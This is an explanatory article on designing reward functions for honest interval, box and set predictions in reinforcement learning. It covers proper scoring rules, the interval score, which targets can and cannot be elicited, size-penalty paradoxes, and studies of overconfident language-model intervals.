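# Reward functions for honest region and set predictions

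## What an honest region or set prediction is

A region or set prediction is an answer that covers many values, such as an interval around a number, a box around an object in a photograph, a mask over the pixels of a tumour, or a list of possible diagnoses. Developers increasingly train models to give such answers by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most sensible rewards lead to the same answer when the model is certain of the truth, but when it is uncertain, the answer depends on the reward.

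Take a model that must draw a box around a ship in fog. The bow, the deck and the waterline are clear, but the stern is not. The ship ends either 60 or 100 pixels from the bow, and the model gives the shorter length a probability of 0.6 and the longer one 0.4. Suppose the reward is intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of overlap in computer vision. It divides the area that two regions A and B share by the area they cover together:

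IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The height of the ship is known, so only the length matters. The ship is 60 pixels long with probability 0.6 and 100 pixels long with probability 0.4. A 60-pixel box scores 1 if the ship is short and 60/100 = 0.6 if it is long, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. This is higher than the average for a 100-pixel box (0.76) or an 80-pixel box (0.77). If the reward instead gives one point whenever the box contains the whole ship, the 100-pixel box always gets the point and the 60-pixel box gets it 60% of the time. A box around the entire photograph also always gets the point.

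The same belief lies behind all these boxes. Whether any of them is honest depends on what the user asked the box to express.

### Two kinds of truth

In many tasks the truth is a single point or label, and the predicted set is meant to contain it. For example, a forecaster says that tomorrow's temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees, or a doctor lists three diagnoses that could explain a rash. The size of the set then expresses only uncertainty, so with perfect knowledge the set would shrink to one value.

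In other tasks the truth is itself a region or a set, and the report should match it. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) treats this situation and prediction intervals in separate sections. Its examples are the region of a blackout, the ground that an avalanche covers and the tumorous tissue in a body. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) gives another example, the area where it will rain tomorrow. Even with perfect knowledge, a report of this kind would still be a region, such as the outline of the tumour, rather than a point.

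People confuse an object's extent with uncertainty about that extent because the two are reported in similar ways. Four coordinates describe a box, but a reader can't tell from them whether the box is long because the ship is long or because the model's estimate of where the ship ends is uncertain.

### Targets and proper rewards

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem of honest forecasting to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The basic object is a scoring function S(x, y), which assigns a number to each pair of a report x and an outcome y. Most recent work treats that number as a penalty. Reversing its sign gives a reward, R = −S, without changing anything else.

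A target is the feature of the belief that the model should report. It might be the mean, a pair of quantiles, or the set of pixels that belong to the ship with a probability of at least one half. Write P for the belief, a probability distribution over the possible truths, and T(P) for the target. A reward is proper for the target if, for every belief P under consideration and every report x,

E[R(T(P), Y)] ≥ E[R(x, Y)], where Y follows P.

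In words, no other report has a higher expected reward than the truthful one. The reward is strictly proper if only truthful reports reach the maximum, and a target is elicitable if some strictly proper reward exists for it. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, state the same inequality for penalties and use the term "consistent" when the target is something less than the full distribution. Honesty here means that the report matches the model's belief, so an honest model can still be wrong about the ship.

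Squared error is the standard example. If μ is the mean of Y, the expected penalty for a report x is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)².

The report doesn't affect the variance, so the unique best choice is x = μ, and squared error elicits the mean. For the ship, the mean is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76 pixels, a length to which the model assigns zero probability. Reporting 76 is honest if the user asked for the mean but misleading if the user wanted the most likely length. A reward is therefore proper only for a particular target. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) gives evaluators two sound options. They can announce the scoring function and let the forecaster work out the best report, or they can name the target and choose a scoring function that is consistent for it. A developer whose prompt names one target while the reward elicits another is following neither option.

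Some targets are not elicitable, and the variance is the simplest example. Suppose a reward made the true variance the unique best report. A model certain that Y is 0 should then report a variance of 0, and so should a model certain that Y is 1. If a third model gives each value a probability of one half, its expected reward for any report is the average of the two certain models' expected rewards for that report. Its best report is therefore also 0, but its true variance is 1/4. Fissler and Ziegel note that the variance, though not elicitable alone, is elicitable together with the mean.

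### Coverage, and why it cannot be the reward

Coverage is the probability that the reported set contains the truth. The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the coverage the user asked for, so α = 0.1 means a nominal level of 90%. A set over-covers if its coverage is above the nominal level and under-covers if it is below.

When the truth is a region, "coverage" is ambiguous. The 76-pixel box has a 60% probability of containing the whole ship, but the average share of the ship inside it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.76, or about 90%. A developer could report either number as the box's coverage.

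A reward that depends only on whether the truth falls inside the set cannot make 90% coverage the single best choice. If the reward is a for a hit and b for a miss, a set with coverage c has an expected reward of ca + (1 − c)b. This is a straight line in c, so its highest point is at 0% or 100% unless a = b, in which case every set has the same expected reward. If hits are rewarded more than misses, the model does best by predicting the whole space, such as an interval from minus infinity to infinity, a box around the whole photograph or a list of every possible diagnosis.

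Exact coverage cannot be the target even if the reward also depends on the interval's endpoints. Brehmer and Gneiting show that "some interval with exactly the requested coverage" is not elicitable, by an averaging argument like the one for the variance. Suppose the interval from 10 to 20 has 90% coverage under each of two models, while the interval from 12 to 25 has 95% coverage under one and 85% under the other. With a strictly proper reward for 90% intervals, the expected reward is strictly higher for 10 to 20 than for 12 to 25 under both models, so it must also be higher under their average. But under the average, 12 to 25 also has exactly 90% coverage and should have the same expected reward as 10 to 20, so no such reward exists.

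There are many possible 90% intervals, so the target must be a specific one, such as the interval that leaves 5% of the probability on either side. The interval score, which penalizes width and misses, elicits that interval.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The belief P is a distribution over recorded answers. It can cover several boxes even though each photograph usually comes with only one recorded box, which the reward compares with the model's box. The model answers without seeing the recorded box, and two photographs that look alike to it can have different recorded boxes.

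Researchers have measured how much those answers vary. In *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026), two experts re-annotated 400 video frames of rip currents, seaward flows that have no sharp edge. Each expert worked on frames the other had annotated, without seeing the earlier labels. The median IoU between their boxes was 0.805. Nearly all matched pairs of boxes and of masks passed an IoU of 0.5, but only 52–68% passed 0.75. Annotators also disagree on objects with clearer edges. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working together, two annotators reached a mean IoU of about 0.89 on faces but only 0.66 and 0.69 on children's left and right hands, where a small shift of the box lowers the IoU more.

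Older datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They found 7,736 misaligned boxes, or 21% of the original annotations, and more than 16,000 objects with no box. When they left out small and doubtful objects, they still found 3,497 misaligned boxes. They also asked at least 11 people to name the class of each object, which gives a distribution over classes instead of the original single label. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) traces disagreement about pedestrians to distance, poor light and crowds in which people hide one another.

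Language adds a different kind of uncertainty. If the request is "the man in the white shirt" and two men wear one, the probability splits between two separate boxes, and anything in between is unlikely. *RAcQUEt* (2024) points out that such referential ambiguity is widespread in human language. The datasets for training and testing models on such requests are also noisy. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked three of them by hand and found labelling errors in 14% of RefCOCO, 24% of RefCOCO+ and 5% of RefCOCOg, including descriptions that did not match their object and inaccurate boxes.

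The reward is computed only from the recorded answer, so it can't distinguish between blur, ambiguity and plain error. Even a proper reward therefore trains a model to report honestly what an annotator would draw, including the annotator's conventions. Dumitriu and colleagues chose to draw tight boxes around the parts of a rip current they were sure of. Boxes computed from the full outlines of the same currents are 20% larger at the median. A model trained on the tight boxes will also report tight boxes, and a lifeguard who takes them for the full extent of the current will underestimate its size.

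### How training applies the reward

A rule-based reward is a short program that checks an answer against the recorded one. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) contrasts this kind of feedback with learned reward models and human preference judgments. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, applied it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. When the task was to find the object that a phrase describes, the reward was the IoU with the annotated box, plus a point for the required answer format. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, describe the same recipe in other work and observe that it judges only the final box, so two answers with the same box earn the same reward even if their written reasoning names different objects. The training method in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model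 samples N answers, eight in the case of Shen and colleagues, and each answer receives an advantage that compares its reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose the recorded ship is 60 pixels long, and five of the eight sampled boxes are 60 pixels long and three are 100. The rewards are 1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.85. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +0.77 for the short boxes and −1.29 for the long ones. On another foggy photograph, the recorded ship is 100 pixels long, so training raises the probability of the long boxes instead. Over many photographs, these changes roughly favour the box with the highest average reward, although dividing by the standard deviation also has its own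 effects on proper rewards.

### A test for any reward

Three steps show which report a reward favours and whether that report gives the user what they asked for.

1. Write the model's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible truths.
2. Find the report with the highest expected reward under that distribution.
3. Compute the coverage of that report and compare it with the request.

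The second step assumes that training finds the optimum. A real model may not reach it, so the test identifies the predictions that the reward favors, which may differ from the ones a given model learns to make.

Suppose the user wants a box that holds the whole ship with a probability of 90%. The 60-pixel box has the highest expected IoU, but it holds the whole ship with a probability of only 60%, so the report under-covers by 30 percentage points. This one case isn't enough to judge IoU, though. If the model had given the short ship a probability of 90%, the same box would have been best, and its coverage would have been exactly 90%. If that probability were 45%, the best box would be 100 pixels long and its coverage would be 100%. With two possible lengths, a model that maximises expected IoU meets the request exactly only when it gives the short ship a probability of 90%.

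## Intervals for numbers and the interval score

When the truth is a single number, one well-known reward passes this test. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972, and statisticians call it the interval score. For an interval from a to b, an outcome y and a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

IS(a, b; y) = (b − a) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. At a nominal level of 90%, 2/α is 20. A forecast of 14 to 19 degrees then costs 5 points if the temperature turns out to be 17, and 5 + 20 × 2 = 45 points if it turns out to be 21.

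### Why the best report is a pair of quantiles

Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end b by a tiny amount δ. The extra width costs δ whatever happens. If the outcome lies above b, the interval is now closer to it by δ, which saves (2/α)δ. The rate at which the expected penalty changes is therefore

∂E[IS]/∂b = 1 − (2/α) P(Y > b).

Setting this to zero gives P(Y > b) = α/2. The same steps for the lower end give P(Y < a) = α/2. The expected penalty is convex in both ends, so this point is the minimum. The result is called the equal-tailed interval, and at the 90% level its ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the belief.

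For a normal belief with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.1, three intervals around the mean have the following expected penalties.

| Half-width | Coverage | Width | Expected cost of misses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 1.645 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

The narrow interval has a smaller width penalty, but its penalty for misses more than cancels that gain. The wide interval almost never misses but loses 6 points every time. The α in the reward determines the level that the model learns. If the prompt asks for 95% intervals and the reward still uses α = 0.1, the best report is a 90% interval.

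The derivative depends on the outcomes only through the probability beyond each end, so the best b does not depend on how far beyond it the outcomes lie. The same is true of the median, for the same reason. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two quantile losses, one for each end. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, describe the quantile loss as a tilted absolute error. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome is above the report and 0.05 when it is below, a ratio of 19 to 1. When both rates are 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the best report is the median.

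### Other scores for the same interval

Many other scores also elicit the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting write the general form with two increasing functions g₁ and g₂ and two positive weights:

S = w₁ [1(y ≤ a) − α/2] [g₁(a) − g₁(y)] + w₂ [1(y ≤ b) − (1 − α/2)] [g₂(b) − g₂(y)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Under some regularity conditions, essentially every strictly proper score for this interval has this form. Two further requirements leave only one choice. The first is translation invariance, which means that adding 10 to the outcome and to both ends leaves the score unchanged. The second is symmetry, which means that an overshoot costs as much as an equal undershoot. Together they force both functions to be straight lines with matching slopes, and the result is the interval score, up to a positive multiple and a term that the forecaster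 can't influence. Anyone who prefers a different score for this interval has to give up one of these properties.

A benchmark may include questions about both a percentage and a national budget, and the budget would dominate any average of interval scores. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking logarithms of both ends and of the outcome before computing the score, which amounts to choosing the logarithm for g₁ and g₂. The width becomes log(b/a), so an interval from 10 to 20 gets the same width penalty as one from 10 million to 20 million. The log version is still proper, because the 95% quantile of log Y is the logarithm of the 95% quantile of Y, but it works only for positive quantities.

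Transforming the penalty itself is riskier. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, caps each task's normalised interval penalty at 10 before averaging, so that a few extreme misses can't dominate. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a capped score is no longer proper. With the same normal belief as before and a cap of 10 on the total penalty, a distant miss receives a penalty of 10 wherever the interval's ends are, so there is less to gain from widening the interval. The best half-width falls from 1.645 to about 1.35, and coverage from 90% to about 82%. A higher cap distorts the interval less, but how high it needs to be depends on how uncertain the model is.

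### The shortest interval

Users often want the shortest interval that has 90% coverage. If the belief is symmetric with a single peak, this is also the equal-tailed interval, so the interval score elicits it. If the belief is skewed, the two intervals differ. Suppose a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so its density is highest at zero and falls steadily. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours and leaves out the times closest to zero, which are the most likely. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30 hours. The expected penalty under the interval score is 3.97 for the equal-tailed interval and 4.30 for the shortest one, so a model that reports the shortest interval loses reward.

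It would be natural to look for another score that elicits the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting show that for broad classes of beliefs there isn't one. They use an example that Frongillo and Kash had devised, which at the 90% level looks like this:

- Belief A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1.
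- Belief B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

Now mix them, with weight λ on B and 1 − λ on A. However small λ is, the stretch from 0 to 1 holds slightly less than 90%, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2. Take any score, and let D be the expected penalty of reporting 0 to 1 minus that of reporting 0 to 2. Expected penalties average in the same way as beliefs, so

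D(λ) = (1 − λ) D(A) + λ D(B).

For a score to be strictly proper, D(A) must be negative, because 0 to 1 is the only right answer under A, and D(λ) must be positive for every λ above zero. But if D(A) is −1 and D(B) is +1, then D is still −0.8 at λ = 0.1. Other values fail too, because D changes gradually with λ, so if D(A) is negative, D(λ) is also negative when λ is just above zero.

This obstacle differs from the one that rules out the variance, where two beliefs shared a right answer (a variance of zero) that was wrong for their mixture. If a target is elicitable, a report that is right under two beliefs must also be right under every mixture of them. This property is called convex level sets. A stricter condition applies when a target allows several right answers. If two beliefs have any right answers in common, those must be exactly the right answers under their mixture. "Some interval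 with 90% coverage" fails this stricter condition, as the earlier example of the interval from 12 to 25 shows. For continuous distributions, the shortest interval meets both conditions but still isn't elicitable, so convex level sets are necessary but not sufficient for elicitability.

People may never hold beliefs with such sharp steps. Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to any family of beliefs that contains one distribution with gaps on both sides of its shortest interval, along with all shifted, rescaled and mixed versions of it. They also prove it for whole-number outcomes with a single most likely value. Fissler and colleagues show that allowing infinite penalties still doesn't make it possible to reward honest reports of the shortest interval. The question is open for beliefs whose density is positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

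Under belief A, the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.056 to 3.5. It is more than three times as long as the shortest interval and includes the range from 1 to 2, where the truth can't be. A developer who needs short intervals could instead have the model report a full distribution, reward it with a proper scoring rule, and compute the shortest interval from that distribution.

### Intervals of a fixed length

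If the user fixes the length instead of the coverage, the problem becomes easier. The modal interval is the interval of a given length that is most likely to contain the outcome. For the waiting time above and a length of one hour, it runs from 0 to 1 and has a coverage of 63%. A hit-or-miss reward, which gives one point if the outcome falls inside the interval and nothing otherwise, elicits the modal interval because the expected reward is the coverage. With the length fixed, the model can't raise its reward by reporting a very wide interval.

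The modal interval maximises coverage for a given length, while the shortest interval minimises length for a given coverage. The two coincide when the fixed length equals that of the shortest interval, but only the modal interval is elicitable for broad classes of beliefs.

Brehmer and Gneiting also prove that hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only strictly proper score for the modal interval. Many rewards for numerical answers are hit-or-miss scores. For example, a reward that accepts any answer within 5 units of the truth elicits the midpoint of the modal interval of length 10. If a developer adds partial credit for near misses to make training smoother, then by the uniqueness result the reward no longer elicits this interval for all beliefs. For whole-number answers with a tolerance of zero, the rule becomes an exact-match reward, and the best report is the most likely value. In all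 these cases, the length is fixed and the coverage is the probability of the interval under the belief, so a reader who sees "42, give or take 5" can't tell whether the chance of a hit is 95% or 20%.

If the reward penalizes length but doesn't fix it, the model has to trade coverage against length, so the interval's coverage again depends on the model's belief.

### One correct interval or all of them

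A continuous belief has infinitely many 90% intervals. Fissler and colleagues distinguish a selective report, which gives one correct answer, from an exhaustive report, which gives the complete set of correct answers. Their main theorem is that, under mild conditions, a target is elicitable in at most one of these senses.

The set of all intervals with at least 90% coverage is elicitable in the exhaustive sense. The reward is simple to describe. Each interval in the reported set earns 0.1 if it contains the outcome and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, multiplied by a positive weight that the developer fixes in advance. An interval with coverage c then has an expected reward of

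0.1c − 0.9(1 − c) = c − 0.9.

Including an interval raises the expected reward if its coverage is above 90% and lowers it if its coverage is below 90%, so the reward has an inclusion threshold of 0.9. The theorem therefore rules out any strictly proper reward for one arbitrary interval from the set.

The two senses conflict because of the same kind of jump that ruled out the shortest interval. Suppose one belief has several right answers and a second belief has only some of them. If a score elicits single answers, the stricter mixing condition applies, so mixing even a little of the second belief into the first removes the extra answers. An exhaustive report would then have to change abruptly after a tiny change in belief, and expected penalties can't produce that jump.

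Exhaustive reports are awkward in practice because the model would have to give a curve that shows, for each possible lower end, the smallest upper end that reaches 90%. Even that curve doesn't always determine the belief. For example, a belief spread evenly between 0 and 1 has the same 50% intervals as some beliefs whose density rises and falls in two regular waves over that range. Asking for specific quantiles is much simpler for a model that answers with two numbers.

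### Counts and other discrete outcomes

When quantiles are not unique, the interval score doesn't determine which ones a model reports. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with a nominal level of 80%, in which a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Exactly 10% of the probability lies on 0, so both 0 and 1 are valid 10% quantiles. Similarly, both 2 and 3 are valid 90% quantiles, which gives four equal-tailed intervals.

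| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected cost of misses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four have the same expected penalty, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. An instruction such as "choose the shortest if several are valid" doesn't help, since no proper score for equal-tailed intervals can reward a model for following it.

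A small change in belief breaks the tie. If 0 and 3 each have a probability of 0.11, the best report is 0 to 3, with 100% coverage. If each has a probability of 0.09, the best report is 1 to 2, with 82% coverage. With discrete outcomes, the best report never covers less than the nominal level but can cover much more. The ship in the fog is another example. At the 90% level, the model's best interval for the ship's length is 60 to 100 pixels, which has 100% coverage, because the next best choice, a single length, would miss too often.

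Developers who check a model's coverage on counts may therefore observe 95% at a nominal level of 90% even when the model is honest and well-informed. Coverage below 90% over many questions cannot be explained by the answers being counts.

### The intervals that language models give

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on discrete outcomes like these. Its benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing, all from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. The recorded answer is the exponent of a power of ten, here 13 for about 10¹³ pennies. The prompt asks for two whole numbers L and U such that the interval from 10^L to 10^U contains the answer with a stated confidence, and it allows L = U if the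 model is sure enough of a single power.

The main models were small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When prompted for 99% intervals, they gave intervals that contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Changing the nominal level in the prompt made little difference to coverage. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 63% at a nominal level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Since the answers are whole powers of ten, a calibrated model's coverage should have been at or above the nominal level.

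Epstein and colleagues score the intervals on the logarithmic scale and use the derivative given above to prove that the best report is the pair of quantiles. At the 99% level, 2/α is 200, so widening an interval by one power of ten adds 1 point to the penalty, and missing the answer by one power of ten adds 200. Extending the top of the interval by another power of ten therefore improves the expected score whenever the chance of an answer above the current end is more than half a percent. The models' intervals were far too narrow by this standard.

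Two corrections helped. The first is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out questions to calculate how much to widen every interval. It brought coverage close to the nominal level. The average penalty of the three models fell from 29.3 to 21.9 at the 90% level and from 293 to 119 at the 99% level.

The second correction ignores the interval that GPT-4o-mini writes and builds one from the whole numbers to which the model assigns the highest probability as the first token of its answer. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The penalty fell at the 95% and 99% levels, but at the 90% level it rose from 27.9 to 33.3, even though coverage had improved by 22 percentage points. The width or poor placement of the new intervals outweighed the gain in coverage, which shows why coverage shouldn't be judged alone.

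The second correction also suggests that part of the problem lies in how the model converts its belief into a written interval. If the token probabilities are spread more widely than the written interval, the interval omits some of the uncertainty those probabilities contain. This evidence is only suggestive, because in part of their analysis Epstein and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities to fit the training questions.

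They propose to explain the flat coverage by what they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that on each query the model works from a random slice of its distribution, holding a share β of the probability, and reports the quantiles of that slice as if it were the whole. As the requested confidence rises, coverage would then approach β but not exceed it. If this is right, the intervals can be corrected without knowing β by asking the same question many times and taking the α/2 quantile of all the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of all the upper ends. In theory, these converge to the quantiles of the full distribution. A β of roughly 0.65 fits the data, but the data would fit equally well if the models gave much the same interval whatever confidence the prompt asked for.

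Larger and newer models respond more to the requested level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about events reported between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search a fixed collection of older news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate comparison of 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the three models tested widened their intervals as the level rose, but too little, so their coverage fell further below the requested level. Asking for 90% intervals, rather than giving no level, raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000.

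Other questions produce much larger gaps. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals around statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, and larger models did better. More reasoning effort widened the intervals overall but did not consistently improve coverage. As in FermiEval, conformal prediction brought most results close to the target.

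All these studies tested released models, none of which had been trained on the interval score. They show that asking a model for a 90% interval is not enough to get one, but they don't show whether rewarding it for one would be enough. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the log version of the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. The derivation guarantees that honest quantiles maximise this reward's expected value, although GRPO doesn't maximise exactly that.

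### A scoring rule for training people

In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) explains why he decided against the interval score for an app that teaches people to make calibrated predictions. His reasons come mostly from user testing. One terrible answer can cancel the points from hundreds of good ones. A person who knows nothing and honestly gives a huge interval gets a huge penalty, where most people would expect zero points. Users also expect to gain points whenever the truth falls inside their interval, and to gain more if it falls near the middle. Adding a constant to the interval score can produce positive scores, but some hits will still score negative or some misses positive.

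These complaints apply to the whole family of proper scores for quantiles. The function g₂ determines both the points lost for raising the upper end and the points lost when the outcome falls above it, so a designer can't adjust the two penalties separately. According to Brehmer and Gneiting, this family is essentially the only one, although Greenberg hoped there might be others.

He therefore gave up properness. His Distance rule, for questions whose rough scale is obvious, works as follows at the 90% level, with all distances measured in hundreds of units:

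- If the truth is inside an interval of width s, the score is 10/(1 + s) in the exact middle and falls along a parabola to zero at either end.
- If the truth is outside by a distance r, the score is −20r − s × r/(1 + r).

A second version uses logarithms for questions where the main task is to find the order of magnitude. The final rules also widen each interval slightly, so that it earns some points when the true value is exactly on its boundary, and cap the loss on one question at about 57 points.

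Greenberg calls the loss of properness a deficit that he accepted willingly. For a normal belief with a standard deviation of 10 units, the interval with the highest expected score under the Distance rule extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, which gives about 99% coverage instead of the requested 90%. A true value near the end of an interval scores almost nothing, so forecasters can raise their expected score by moving the ends well away from the likely values, and for an interval this short the penalty for extra width is too small to prevent it.

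People who practise with the app are unlikely to find this optimum by trial and error, and they can also see a calibration curve, which plots how often they are right against their stated confidence. But reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring answer over many thousands of attempts, and a model trained on this score alone would not be corrected by a calibration curve.

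## Paying for a hit and charging for size

Few designers would begin with the interval score. A more obvious reward pays one point if the reported set C contains the truth y, and charges λ for each unit of the set's size:

R(C, y) = 1(y ∈ C) − λ × |C|.

|C| is a length for numbers and an area for positions in an image, and the developer fixes λ in advance. If only hits counted, the model would do best by reporting everything, and the size penalty prevents this. But the penalty also makes the coverage of the best report depend on how uncertain the model is.

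### The best report is a density level set

Suppose the model's belief has density p. The chance that C contains the truth is the integral of p over C, so the expected reward is

E[R] = ∫_C (p(y) − λ) dy.

Each point adds p(y) − λ to the expected reward, whatever else is in the set, so the best report is the set of all points where the density p(y) is above λ. Statisticians call this a density level set. If the model may report only a single interval, the density must equal λ at both ends, which the UBC course notes *Decision theoretic set estimation* derive by differentiation.

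For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, the best interval extends on each side of the mean by

h = σ √(2 ln(1/(λσ√(2π)))),

as long as the peak of the density is above λ. With λ = 0.1 the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation | Width of best report | Its coverage | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 96% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 90% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 4.70 | 76% | 6.58 |
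| 3 | 4.53 | 55% | 9.87 |
| 4 | empty set | 0% | 13.16 |

This reward produces good 90% intervals on questions with a standard deviation near 1, so a developer who tested it only on those would miss its failure at larger standard deviations. At a standard deviation of 4, the density peaks at 0.0997, just below λ, so including any part of the line lowers the expected reward. A 90% interval would earn 0.9 points on average and lose 1.32 to the size charge, while the empty set would score zero. The reward therefore causes the most under-coverage on questions where the model is most uncertain.

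The widths are also misleading. They rise to 4.84 at a standard deviation of about 2.4 and then shrink, so a reader who takes a short interval as a sign of confidence would trust the model more at a standard deviation of 3 than at 2. If the answer format doesn't allow an empty set, the model can report a single point, such as "from 17 to 17", which looks like complete certainty but, like the empty set, has an expected reward of zero.

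The course notes suggest lowering the charge until the interval holds 95% of the probability. This works for one known belief. But for normal beliefs, the λ that gives 90% coverage is 0.103/σ, so it halves when the standard deviation doubles. A developer who tunes one λ for many questions can get the average coverage right, but confident answers will still over-cover and uncertain ones will under-cover.

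### When a level set is what the user wants

This reward is strictly proper for the density level set, apart from points where the density is exactly λ. The level set is also the smallest set with its coverage, because any other set of the same size must swap some points above the threshold for points below it. But the user has no control over that coverage. Fixing the coverage instead brings back the problem of the shortest interval, and allowing sets of any shape doesn't solve it. Fissler and colleagues show that no score with finite expected values elicits the full collection of smallest regions at a given coverage.

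A level set is the right thing to ask for when a larger set takes more time or money to act on. Suppose a rescue service would use up to 200 flight hours to find a missing boat, and searching one square kilometre takes two hours. Then λ is 2/200, or 0.01 per square kilometre, and the service should search wherever the probability per square kilometre is above 1%. If the boat could be anywhere in a huge area, the probability may be below 1% per square kilometre everywhere, and the service should wait for better information. The level set is then empty, which is a sensible answer because no square kilometre is worth the two hours it takes to search. An empty set would be a bad answer for someone who had asked where the boat was 90% likely to be.

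The measure of size also has to suit the type of outcome. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (2009) considers quantities that may be exactly zero. Adding the point zero to an interval can raise its coverage without adding length, so the best report under a pure length charge always includes zero. A language model allowed to list several ranges could exploit this on questions about counts by listing every whole number up to a million as a separate point, for a total length of zero. For counts, the charge should depend on how many values the set contains.

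### The paradox of the vanishing interval

Statisticians encountered the empty-set problem long before anyone trained language models. The same 2009 paper credits Faith with introducing the linear size penalty for confidence sets in 1976. Theorists liked it because they judge such sets by both volume and coverage, and combining the two in a single loss function lets them apply decision theory. In *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, Casella and Hwang (1991) worked out when a worst-case solution for the combined loss is equivalent to one for the two measures separately.

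Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, then showed how badly the linear loss can perform in a textbook problem. A statistician has n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation and wants an interval for the mean. With the standard noninformative prior, the belief about the mean is a Student's t distribution centred on the sample average with scale s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. For ten measurements, this density peaks at 1.23/s, so with λ = 0.1 the best interval has zero length once the data are noisy enough that s exceeds 12.3.

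The paradox doesn't depend on the prior. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) gives a version that James Berger had described to Casella and colleagues. Under the linear loss, a rule that cuts the usual t interval to length zero whenever s is large enough can dominate the usual interval, meaning that its expected loss is never higher and is sometimes lower. The rule misses more often, but the reduction in length more than offsets the extra misses.

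Casella and colleagues proposed replacing the linear charge with a nonlinear one, and *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* describes a version that rises with width but never exceeds 1. For example, the charge for an interval of width w could be w/(w + 10). With this charge, the best interval for a normal belief is never empty and always has at least 94% coverage. Its coverage is about 96% at a standard deviation of 1, 95% at 4 and 99% at 20. This is a large improvement on the linear charge, but the coverage still varies and the developer can't set it to 90% with this formula. The improvement also depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. With a heavy-tailed belief such as a Cauchy distribution, the empty set is again the best report once the scale exceeds about 8.

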